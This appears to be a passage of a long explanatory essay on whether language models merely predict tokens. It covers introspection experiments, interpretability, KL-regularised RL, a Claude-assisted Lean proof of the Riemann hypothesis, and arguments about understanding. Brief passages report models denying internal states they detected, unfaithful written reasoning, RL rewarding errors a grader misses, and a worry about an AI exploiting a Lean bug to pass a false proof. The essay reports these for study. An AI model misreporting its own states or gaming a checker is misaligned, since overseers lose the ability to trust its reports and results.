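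This is like asking a woman which songs she likes and comparing her answers with her own playlist and her twin sister's. If her answers fit both playlists equally well, she may know a lot about the tastes of people like her, but nothing suggests that she is consulting her own tastes.

The models' answers fitted their own probabilities no better than we would expect from such similarity. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two for grammar never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when the models chose between possible next words, including in nonsense sentences with no right answer. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better. But their result means that asking a model about grammar doesn't test quite the same knowledge as measuring its probabilities.

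*Looking Inward* (2024) had reported a more positive result. Models trained to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, did so better than other models trained on the same facts, although Song and colleagues object that the other models may have been too different for a fair comparison. Even after this training in self-prediction, the models failed on longer answers and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would change their own answer, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson's participants couldn't report.

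### Planting a thought in a model

Better evidence that models have some access to their own states comes from changing a state and checking whether the model's report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models:

1. Make a steering vector for a word such as "bread", as in the planning experiments. This is the model's internal pattern for bread.
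2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into it, and ask whether it detects one. Add the pattern while it answers.
3. Count a success only if the model reports a thought before mentioning the word, and then names it correctly.

The order matters because a model that had already written "bread" could work out the answer by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials where no pattern was added. Adding the patterns didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more agreeable.

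Most trials failed, however. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When a trial succeeded, the model sometimes described the thought as too intense or out of place. Lindsey couldn't check these descriptions and warns that the model may have invented them.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in Lund. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it didn't fit, then asked about it. The model's answer was that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before that point, its answer was that the word was intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's judgement of whether the word was its own must have depended on its earlier internal state. The Swedish speakers often judged by what they heard instead, but the comparison is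 loose because the colour they heard was a believable mistake and "bread" was not.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found similar abilities in open models and partly explained how one of them, Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, detects an injection. Some features respond to unusual changes in the model's activity and switch off others that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on mostly different parts of the network, so a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

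The base version of Gemma showed no such ability. It reported a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In tests on another model, OLMo, the ability appeared during post-training, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Training only on good answers was not enough.

Other effects of post-training hide the ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and often to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern behind refusals from Gemma, it detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, though false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that open models usually deny an injection even when the probabilities they give to possible answers show that they detected it. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it detected nothing.

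*Latent Introspection* also describes research in which models that passed the detection test couldn't reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a matching change to their text. The models may just be detecting that something is unusual. A model could also notice an injected word without knowing how it normally chooses words, so these results are compatible with the addition case.

### What developers can explain

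Developers can examine some of a model's internal computation instead of relying on what it reports. In one of the simpler cases Lindsey and colleagues traced, Haiku had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku wrote "Sacramento". Haiku also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which ran at the same time.

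Some of their findings would have been very hard to guess. A feature that Haiku used to add 6 and 9 also helped it predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, though nobody had asked it to add anything. The journal dates from about 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995.

But Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. Researchers needed a few hours to understand the part they could see, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and current systems often work through thousands. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on. The researchers could trace how Haiku worked backward from the suggested answer to the false cosine, but they couldn't explain why it used the suggestion.

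Researchers have all the numbers in a model but can't explain most of them. Anyone who has the weights can read every one, copy the model, and run it twice on the same text with a single change. For the brain, researchers lack most of the measurements as well as the explanation. Even recordings of single neurons, like those Khanna and colleagues made during speech, cover only a tiny fraction of the brain's cells, and nobody can rerun Ana's conversation with the idea of the book removed.

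Outsiders often can't see the numbers inside a model either, but the reason is commercial. Song and colleagues used only open models because they needed probabilities that most companies don't give researchers.

### What shared ignorance can support

Ignorance about both brains and language models is no reason to think they work alike, especially since any complicated system probably has parts it can't report on. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of brain cells that help people keep track of where they are. Neuroscientists describe the cells' activity as a doughnut shape in many dimensions, but people aren't aware of this shape as they walk around. Similarly, asking Haiku how it counts characters could not have revealed the coiled curve it uses.

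Not knowing how words are produced weakens the case of people who are very confident that they really think while a model only predicts. Nisbett and Wilson's results are a good reason to doubt that people can tell from their own experience how they produce language. The fact that a model produces one token at a time doesn't show how it chooses each token. Their claim could still be true, but they would need other evidence for it, such as experiments on planning.

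People who are confident that models think as we do also can't rely on what models say about themselves. If a model says that it carried the 1 when adding, or that a thought felt intense, that doesn't show that it carried the 1 or felt anything. Its denials are no more reliable, since post-training affects those too.

### Knowing what one means

A critic can reply that people usually know what they mean to say, even if they don't know how they find the words. Someone who can't remember the word "colander" can still describe the thing for draining pasta, and will reject "saucepan" if a friend suggests it. They must know something about what they mean before they have the word.

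This reply is largely right. Nisbett and Wilson found that people were wrong about what had caused their answers, which is different from not knowing what the answers meant. The students who said "Tide" knew they were naming a detergent. Konopka's evidence also fits the view that speakers know what they mean, since people shown the pictures prepared to distinguish one dress from another before they started talking.

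Lind and colleagues would say that this knowledge is often less complete than it feels. In conversation, people rarely have a right answer on a screen to check their words against, and they may settle on what they meant partly by hearing what they said. This is plausible when someone is still forming an opinion, but much less so when they ask for the salt.

The reply therefore weakens the third step of the parity argument. Speakers can't see how they find their words, but they often know the message they want to convey, and a comparison with next-token prediction leaves that out. Their testimony is better evidence that they have a message than of how they turn it into words.

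Models may still have something comparable. Opus 4.1 sometimes used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended a word, and Haiku represented "rabbit" internally before it began the line. But a model's own account is poor evidence of whether it has a message, and interventions like those in the planning experiments are a better way to find out.

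## What trained assistants do beyond predicting text

"Next-token predictor" describes base models best, but few people use them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have been through post-training, and people disagree about whether the description still fits these assistants.

Tyler Austin Harper wrote in *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, a June 2025 essay for *The Atlantic*, that language models write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", not by thinking. He added that they don't understand anything and never will.

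Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She calls claims like Harper's "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely technically false but still mislead well-informed readers. According to Piper, learning to predict text is only the first stage of training, and almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in assistants comes from the later stages.

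### GPT-2 and the president in 1880

Piper put the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with an invented president who resigned in his final year and was elected to Congress in 1887. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it treated the instruction as more text to continue and wrote about the letters of a Mrs Taylor. Claude responded to the same request with a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was indeed president that year. (Asked to criticise its poem, Claude pointed out that the first line doesn't scan.)

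GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, as Piper admits, so her comparison doesn't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of size. A large base model can often answer such a question if the text looks like a quiz, because in a quiz the answer usually follows the question. Her test is good evidence that post-training teaches a model to treat a question as a request, but weaker evidence that the intelligence comes from post-training.

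Another of her arguments doesn't work. She points out that assistants can write very surprising text when asked, and wonders how they could if they only ever produced the likeliest next token. But surprising text is likely to follow a request for it, so a good predictor would write it too.

One reader commented under the article that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. The reader argued that fine-tuning "shifts the distribution of predictions", while almost all the information is already in the base model. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers such critics with a comparison to evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but people doing sums aren't thinking about sex, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. This is a good reply to anyone who infers how a system works from what shaped it, but it doesn't settle whether assistants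 are still predicting text.

### Training on rewards

In pretraining, the correct answer at each position in a text is the token the writer used. Reinforcement learning, a large part of post-training, often has no correct next token. The model writes a whole reply, and a person, another model or an automatic checker gives it a score, called the reward. Two replies with no sentence in common can both get the highest reward.

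Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, so that the model doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining. The quantity to maximise is then:

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the replies that the new model writes, and it is zero if the probabilities are the same. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

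This problem has an exact solution, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives for both human feedback and automatic checking:

best probability of a reply = base probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of base probability × exp(reward/β) over all possible replies. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Write b for the base model's probabilities, p for the new model's and p* for the ones in the formula. Then:

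average reward − β × KL(p, b)
= β × average of log[b × exp(reward/β) / p]
= β × log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first step moves the reward inside the logarithm, and the second replaces b × exp(reward/β) with Z × p*. Z doesn't depend on the new model, so training can only affect the last term. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when p and p* are the same, so p* gives the highest possible score.

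Suppose a base model gives the correct answer to a question with probability 0.1 and a wrong one with probability 0.9. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and β is 0.25. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β) gives about 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46 for the correct answer and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the wrong one. Dividing 5.46 by the total of 6.36 gives a new probability of about 0.86 for the correct answer.

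The table compares this with some other probabilities the model could have ended up with:

| Probability of the correct answer | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (base model) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Always giving the correct answer scores worse than giving it 86% of the time, because going above 86% increases the penalty for drifting from the base model more than it increases the reward. If β, the weight on that penalty, were 0.1, the best probability would be above 0.999. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if β is zero, the objective doesn't refer to the base model.

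*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model's probabilities as a starting belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In the example, this evidence raises the odds of the correct answer from 1:9 to about 6:1.

### A word chosen for where it leads

The formula supports much of what Piper's critic said. Post-training shifts probabilities, and the result still depends on the base model's probabilities. If the base model would never produce a reply, that reply's probability remains zero, however good the reply is. The chain rule also lets us write the new probabilities for whole replies as next-token probabilities.

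But the chain rule would allow this whatever the model had learned to do, so "it only shifts the probabilities" puts no limit on how much the model has changed. It also leaves out what the shift depends on. Suppose that, in the same example, the base model starts its reply with either "Let", which usually leads to working through the problem, or "The", which usually leads straight to an answer:

| First word | Base probability | Replies that end correctly | Probability after training |
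|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 0.2 | 40% | 0.71 |
| The | 0.8 | 2.5% | 0.29 |

The last column starts from the average of exp(reward/β) over the replies that begin with each word. This average is 0.4 × 54.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 22.4 for "Let" and 2.34 for "The". Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 4.49 and 1.87, so "Let" has 71% of the total.

Training made "Let" more likely because replies that begin with it tend to turn out well, not because the word itself was rewarded. The base probability of 0.2 estimates how often a writer would use "Let" here, and one could check it against real texts, whereas the probability of 0.71 after training doesn't estimate what any writer would do. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model trained this way a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and "policy" seems a better word for it than "predictor".

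Harper's phrase about guessing what is "likely to follow" describes a base model well but an assistant poorly. Assistants do still generate text using next-token probabilities, though.

The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates, and it can't show how much of an assistant's ability comes from each stage of training. Piper and her critic may both be right about that, because a base model could contain most of the knowledge but use it reliably only after post-training. Instruction tuning similarly improved a planning ability that Gemma 2 2B already had.

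### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it in terms of chance in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title makes fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots". If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to one million. There are 78,498. The hypothesis says that for numbers up to n, this gap is never much bigger than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is one million.

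The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code proves the hypothesis itself and not a similar statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 files, all of which passed. Aaronson had worried that an AI could exploit a bug in Lean to get a false proof accepted. Two of the checkers address this because they come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

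Alpöge contributed a lot. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart to the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics, and guided Claude towards a way of replacing the step that fails for whole numbers. The replacement was a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. It is therefore hard to argue that Alpöge did all the reasoning.

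Claude can't have copied the proof from its training text either, since nobody had published one. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on a different proof without AI and had shown colleagues a draft of over 900 pages, but he hadn't finished it.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts "fuzzy and statistical" AI models with Lean's strictly literal checker. The checker can only accept or reject a proof it is given, so the statistical system, not Lean, had to come up with the steps.

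Lean probably helped Claude correct its mistakes. If one line in a million had contained an uncorrected error, the chance of getting all 17 million lines right would have been about one in 24 million. This kind of checking can stop errors from accumulating as they do in LeCun's argument.

Claude's proof refutes the claim that a system that writes one token at a time can't reason through a hard problem. Anyone who says Claude found the proof without "really" reasoning would need to explain what real reasoning would have added.

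### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

Mathematics may be a special case, because a computer can check the answers. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

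The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on more ordinary work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects where judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models in its comparison.

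The best score on freelance projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, after sceptics such as Gary Marcus had argued that next-word predictors would soon reach diminishing returns. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, describes their argument that such models could only approximate existing human knowledge more and more closely. People who say that models "just" predict text often make the same prediction. Progress could still slow down, but the fact that models output tokens is not a good enough reason to expect it to.

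### What current models still get wrong

Claude Fable 5.2 also produced lower-quality work than the professional on nearly six in ten of the index's projects.

Models also still produce mathematical arguments that look right but aren't. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson noted that mathematicians had withdrawn several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but none that had one. Training can leave such errors in place because pretraining rewards probable text, whether or not it is true, and reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts, including subtle mistakes it fails to detect. Human mathematicians publish wrong proofs too, so a wrong proof is a reason to check the model's next one, but it doesn't show that the model was only predicting text.

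The pattern of failures is less human. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2025 Apple study in which researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and a few are smaller than average, which doesn't change how many he has. Every model tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Those models are now old, but newer ones are still uneven. Success at one task predicts success at another less reliably for a model than for a person. Someone who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would almost certainly be good at simpler mathematics.

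### Understanding the proof

The Riemann proof is also almost unreadable. Alpöge said a written version ran to over 250,000 pages and was too bad to publish. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the figure a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also let the proof grow for fun and expects most of it is unnecessary, so its length is weak evidence that Claude couldn't have written a clearer one.

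The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that make it true. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, similarly objects that the AI's proof doesn't answer the question "why?".

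These complaints about what mathematicians have learned so far are reasonable, but they don't settle what Claude understands. Claude's work on the chain of transformations is evidence of understanding if that means being able to find an idea and use it correctly. The evidence is much weaker if understanding also requires being able to explain the idea to someone else, since even Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts, based on a machine-written one, might make no sense.

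The proof is not evidence about whether Claude is conscious, because the same 17 million lines would be correct whether or not Claude had any experience. Piper suspects that some people who call models unintelligent really mean that the models aren't conscious. If so, she argues, they should say that instead of talking about token prediction.

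## Whether the description rules out understanding

Someone who says that Claude doesn't understand its proof of the Riemann hypothesis may mean that it can't really do mathematics, that its symbols mean nothing to it, or that it has no experiences. Similarly, "merely statistical" can mean that a model learned from data, that its output consists of probabilities, or that it uses only surface patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together.

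Learning from data doesn't prevent understanding. Children learn the word "dog" from hearing it around dogs, and they still know what it means.

Giving probabilities doesn't rule out understanding. A weather service may run a simulation of the atmosphere 50 times with slightly different starting conditions, and forecast a 70% chance of rain because it rained in 35 of the runs. The forecast is a probability, but the program reached it by calculating how air and water move.

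Using only surface patterns would be an obstacle to understanding. Shannon's method of copying words out of books could produce "the kettle is boiling" without using any facts about kettles. Some critics think language models work this way. In These Times' *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* reports Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's view that ChatGPT holds a lot of information about which words are similar and which are likely in which contexts, and is nothing more than "souped-up autocomplete". This is a claim about what happens inside the model, so it needs evidence beyond the fact that the model learned from text and outputs probabilities.

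### Three senses of understanding

Suppose a friend tells Ana, "There's a wasp on your sandwich." Her understanding of the sentence could be any of these:

- An ability. She can work out that she shouldn't take a bite, explain why, and put the sentence in other words.
- A grasp of meaning. She connects "wasp" with wasps and realises that her friend is warning her.
- A conscious experience. It feels like something to her to get the point.

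The abilities we call understanding usually occur together in people, so one word covers them all. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that critics of language models wrongly treat understanding as a single, uniform thing. They think models acquire one kind, knowledge of the structure of language, and see no theoretical reason not to count this as real understanding. But a critic can accept that there are several kinds and still think models lack the ones that matter most.

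In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner avoid the word "understanding" and divide competence with meanings into two parts. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to one another, as in defining "wasp" or deducing that a wasp can sting. Referential competence is the ability to connect words to the world, as in pointing to a wasp. A system that had received only text could be very good at definitions and deductions but unable to pick out a wasp.

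Ability is the easiest sense of understanding to test, though single failures can mislead. Deflationists hold that all attributions of mental states to language models are mistaken. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) warn them against relying on isolated failures. One example is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on his son exclaims, "That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models gave this answer even when people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead of the father.

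On that occasion, the models were probably following a familiar pattern, but people do this too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah. A broad pattern of failures is better evidence against understanding. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests and only guesses on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student memorised the answers.

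### The octopus, the room and the table

The best-known argument that language models can't grasp meaning is a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but after listening for a long time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

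The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea, because B used to respond to similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

The argument behind the story goes like this:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers intend to convey with it, which usually involves something outside language.
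2. A model trained only on text receives the expressions and nothing else.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning.

Step 3 is the weakest. With enough messages, the octopus could learn that bears attack people, that sticks are long and hard, and that animals back away from sharp points. It could then give A decent advice. Text contains a lot of information about how things are related, and the model that memorised pairs of neighbouring bus stops also learned the layout of the whole network without being shown it. The octopus would still not recognise a bear if it saw one, so it would have much more inferential competence than referential competence.

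GPT-2 gave no useful advice when Bender and Koller tried the bear message on it. Current assistants handle such questions easily, but a critic can reply that the web is full of advice about bears. To answer that objection, researchers need tasks that don't resemble anything in the training text.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about the costs of large models and the biases in their training data. But it also argues that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. On this view, readers supply the meaning themselves. Bender still holds this view in a 2026 interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA*. She says that there is no mind behind the text, and that we imagine one because people draw on context and knowledge when they speak. She also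 blames design choices for this impression, such as having chatbots call themselves "I".

This is a good explanation of why people would believe in a mind even if there weren't one. But they would also believe in one if there were, so their belief is weak evidence either way.

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is a more general argument that no program could understand language just by running. The man in the room follows rules based only on the shapes of Chinese characters, and Searle argued that this never amounts to knowing what the characters mean. Miessler instead used the thought experiment to suggest that brains are Chinese rooms too.

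A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man following the rules is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. His opponents can reply that the man would be running a second mind whose understanding he has no access to. It is hard to see how either side could prove its case, since they disagree about what the example shows.

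Searle's argument applies to any computer program, even one that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If he is right, language models don't understand language, but the reason isn't that they predict the next token.

In Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, a large team writes down a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length, and a machine looks up the right one each time. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers generally agree that this machine wouldn't be intelligent, even if nobody could tell its conversation from a person's. They compare the machine to a student who has found the answer key.

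Block's machine is a strong reason not to judge intelligence by conversation alone, but it doesn't describe language models well, because they are far too small to contain its table of conversations. But models do memorise some of their training text, so Millière and Buckner treat lookup as the hypothesis that any other explanation must improve on. For the tasks the planning experiments covered, planning explains the models' behaviour better than lookup does.

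In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) makes a more recent objection to judging models by their behaviour. Engineers built them to produce the signs that people take for thought, so he considers it circular to evaluate them by those signs. This is a fair point about friendliness and fluency, which developers train for directly, but it is less convincing about hard problems. A driving school also trains its students to pass a test, but a student who passes on unfamiliar roads can drive.

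In *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish translation of their September 2026 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender respond to the year's results in mathematics. They point out that companies can easily tune models on problems with checkable answers. They also note that mathematicians found some of OpenAI's results less new than they first seemed and accused the company of plagiarism. These are good reasons to check where a result came from. But the essay appeared before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which copying isn't a plausible explanation.

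### Hammers, strings and levels of optimisation

The redescription fallacy is concluding that a system lacks an ability just because it can be described in simple terms. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the arguments that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings, and that a brain can't think because it is only neurons firing. To avoid the fallacy, a critic also needs evidence that no system of that description could have the ability in question.

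A description of how a system works can sometimes show what it can't do. For example, a system that looks only at the last word can't capture all of English grammar. But saying that a system predicts the next token rules out very little, as Malach's theorem about simple predictors shows.

Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that models understand anything. The description "hammers and strings" fits a piano, but it also fits a box of loose parts that can't play a chord. Whether a model understands depends on how its parts work together.

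In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that critics confuse several levels at which a system can be described. He thinks people and language models each have a similar set:

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution selects for survival and reproduction | Companies design for profit |
| Learning | The brain predicts what it will sense next | The network predicts the next token |
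| What learning produces | Knowledge of the world, such as that tigers pounce | Probably a similar model of the world |
| Fine detail | Strange mathematical patterns in brain cells | Strange mathematical patterns in the network |

Alexander argues that how a model was trained doesn't tell us what it does when it answers a question. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but as an adult, the same person adds by carrying the one, without thinking about the teacher. Alexander also compares next-token prediction to evolution, because more people know about evolution than about predictive coding, but he admits that this mixes up two levels. Next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding, while evolution corresponds to the AI company's pursuit of profit.

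The comparison with evolution is safer than the one with predictive coding, because it is well established that evolution shaped brains, while the evidence that they learn mainly by predicting is still disputed. One clear case of a system that does more than it was selected or trained to do is enough to show that the critics' inference is unreliable.

The row on what learning produces is harder to defend. Alexander writes only that a model's thoughts "probably" look like a model of the world, and experiments on the internals of models suggest that this varies by task. Haiku keeps track of the length of a line, while the models in the original bus-map task learned only a shortcut. The argument from levels explains why we have to look inside models, but we can't use it to predict what they have learned.

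### A sum and a report of pain

Some critics argue that training explains a model's behaviour so well that there is no need to mention a mind. Grzankowski and colleagues think such a debunking explanation has to meet two conditions:

- Competition: accepting it means rejecting the mental explanation.
- Better explanation: it is better than the mental explanation.

Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answers 95. The mental explanation is that it worked out the sum, and the debunking explanation is that it learned to predict the next token from text containing many sums. Both can be true, because predicting what comes after "36 + 59 =" is an arithmetic problem, and learning to add is a good way to solve it. Haiku did calculate this sum, though not by the method it described. If it had only looked up a stored answer, it wouldn't have worked out the sum, but we can't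 conclude from the training objective that it did this.

The debunking explanation isn't better, either. "It predicted the next token" would fit a wrong answer, such as 94 or "fish", just as well as the correct answer, 95. "It can add" leads us to expect correct answers to other sums, which we can check. The debunking explanation is simpler because it doesn't mention mental states, but simplicity is a reason to prefer an explanation only when the alternatives are otherwise equally good.

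Now suppose the model writes "That hurts." The mental explanation is that it felt pain. The debunking explanation is that people wrote many descriptions of their pain, and the model learned to write similar ones. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that explanations like these plausibly do compete, since the training text could fully explain the words even if the model felt nothing.

The debunking explanation also seems better here. It leads us to expect that a model asked to play a dentist's patient will complain of toothache, even though it has no teeth. Supposing that the model really feels pain doesn't help us predict what it will write.

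A system that keeps getting new sums right must have some way of adding, but a system can describe pain perfectly without feeling any, as actors often do.

This makes the model's report very weak evidence of pain, but it doesn't show that the model feels nothing. Children also learn to say "it hurts" from other people, and that is no reason to doubt them. But the report was most of the evidence we had for pain in a language model, whereas children also cry before they can talk and have nervous systems like those of adults.

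Grzankowski and colleagues are cautious about consciousness but more willing to talk about a model's beliefs. On some philosophical accounts, a belief is just an internal state with the right content and effects. Haiku's internal link between Dallas and Texas might qualify, since replacing Texas with California inside the model changed the capital it named. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that human belief may involve more, such as emotion or self-awareness, but argue that a model meeting the simpler conditions would still have a basic kind of mental state. A deflationist can refuse to call that state a belief, but the two sides may then agree about everything it does and disagree mainly about the word.

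### Following the rules of an invented language

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, invented languages to try to separate meaning from surface patterns. They described the rules in English and gave no examples of correct output. The rules called for text that would be very unlikely in any real language, so a system that relied only on familiar word patterns should fail to follow them.

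They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without written reasoning before the answer, and ran each task 50 times. Llama was the only base model.

One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw". The researchers asked for an ordinary story, for an ordinary story after listing the rare pairs in the prompt, or for a story in a new language made of those pairs. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list, after the researchers removed text that wasn't part of the story:

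| Task | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, rare pairs listed in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in the new language | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

If the models were just repeating letters from the prompt, the last two rows should be similar. Mentioning the pairs had a small effect, but asking the models to use them had a far larger one.

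In another set of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". When told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs. This is weaker evidence, because a request for something random might make unusual words more likely even if the model has little grasp of what "unrelated" means.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one language, "-qw" marked the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The models had to follow about 15 such rules at once. All of them came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, which is a low bar, but Qwen with reasoning sometimes produced the exact translation.

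In an even harder version, the answer used none of the characters in the prompt. For instance, where the prompt had "two", the answer needed "2". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65. The next best was GPT-4o with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

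These results count strongly against the claim that all the tested models use only surface patterns. To get a translation exactly right, Qwen must have kept track of features such as tense and possession while changing their symbols. But the evidence is weakest for pure next-token training, because Llama did not use rare letter pairs reliably more often when it had to write in the new language than when the prompt only listed the pairs.

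Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which models did almost as well after researchers cut out half of the written reasoning. That is a good reason not to treat the text as a faithful record of how a model reached its answer. But producing the text can still help, since turning reasoning on raised Qwen's score on the hardest translation from at most 0.06 to 0.65.

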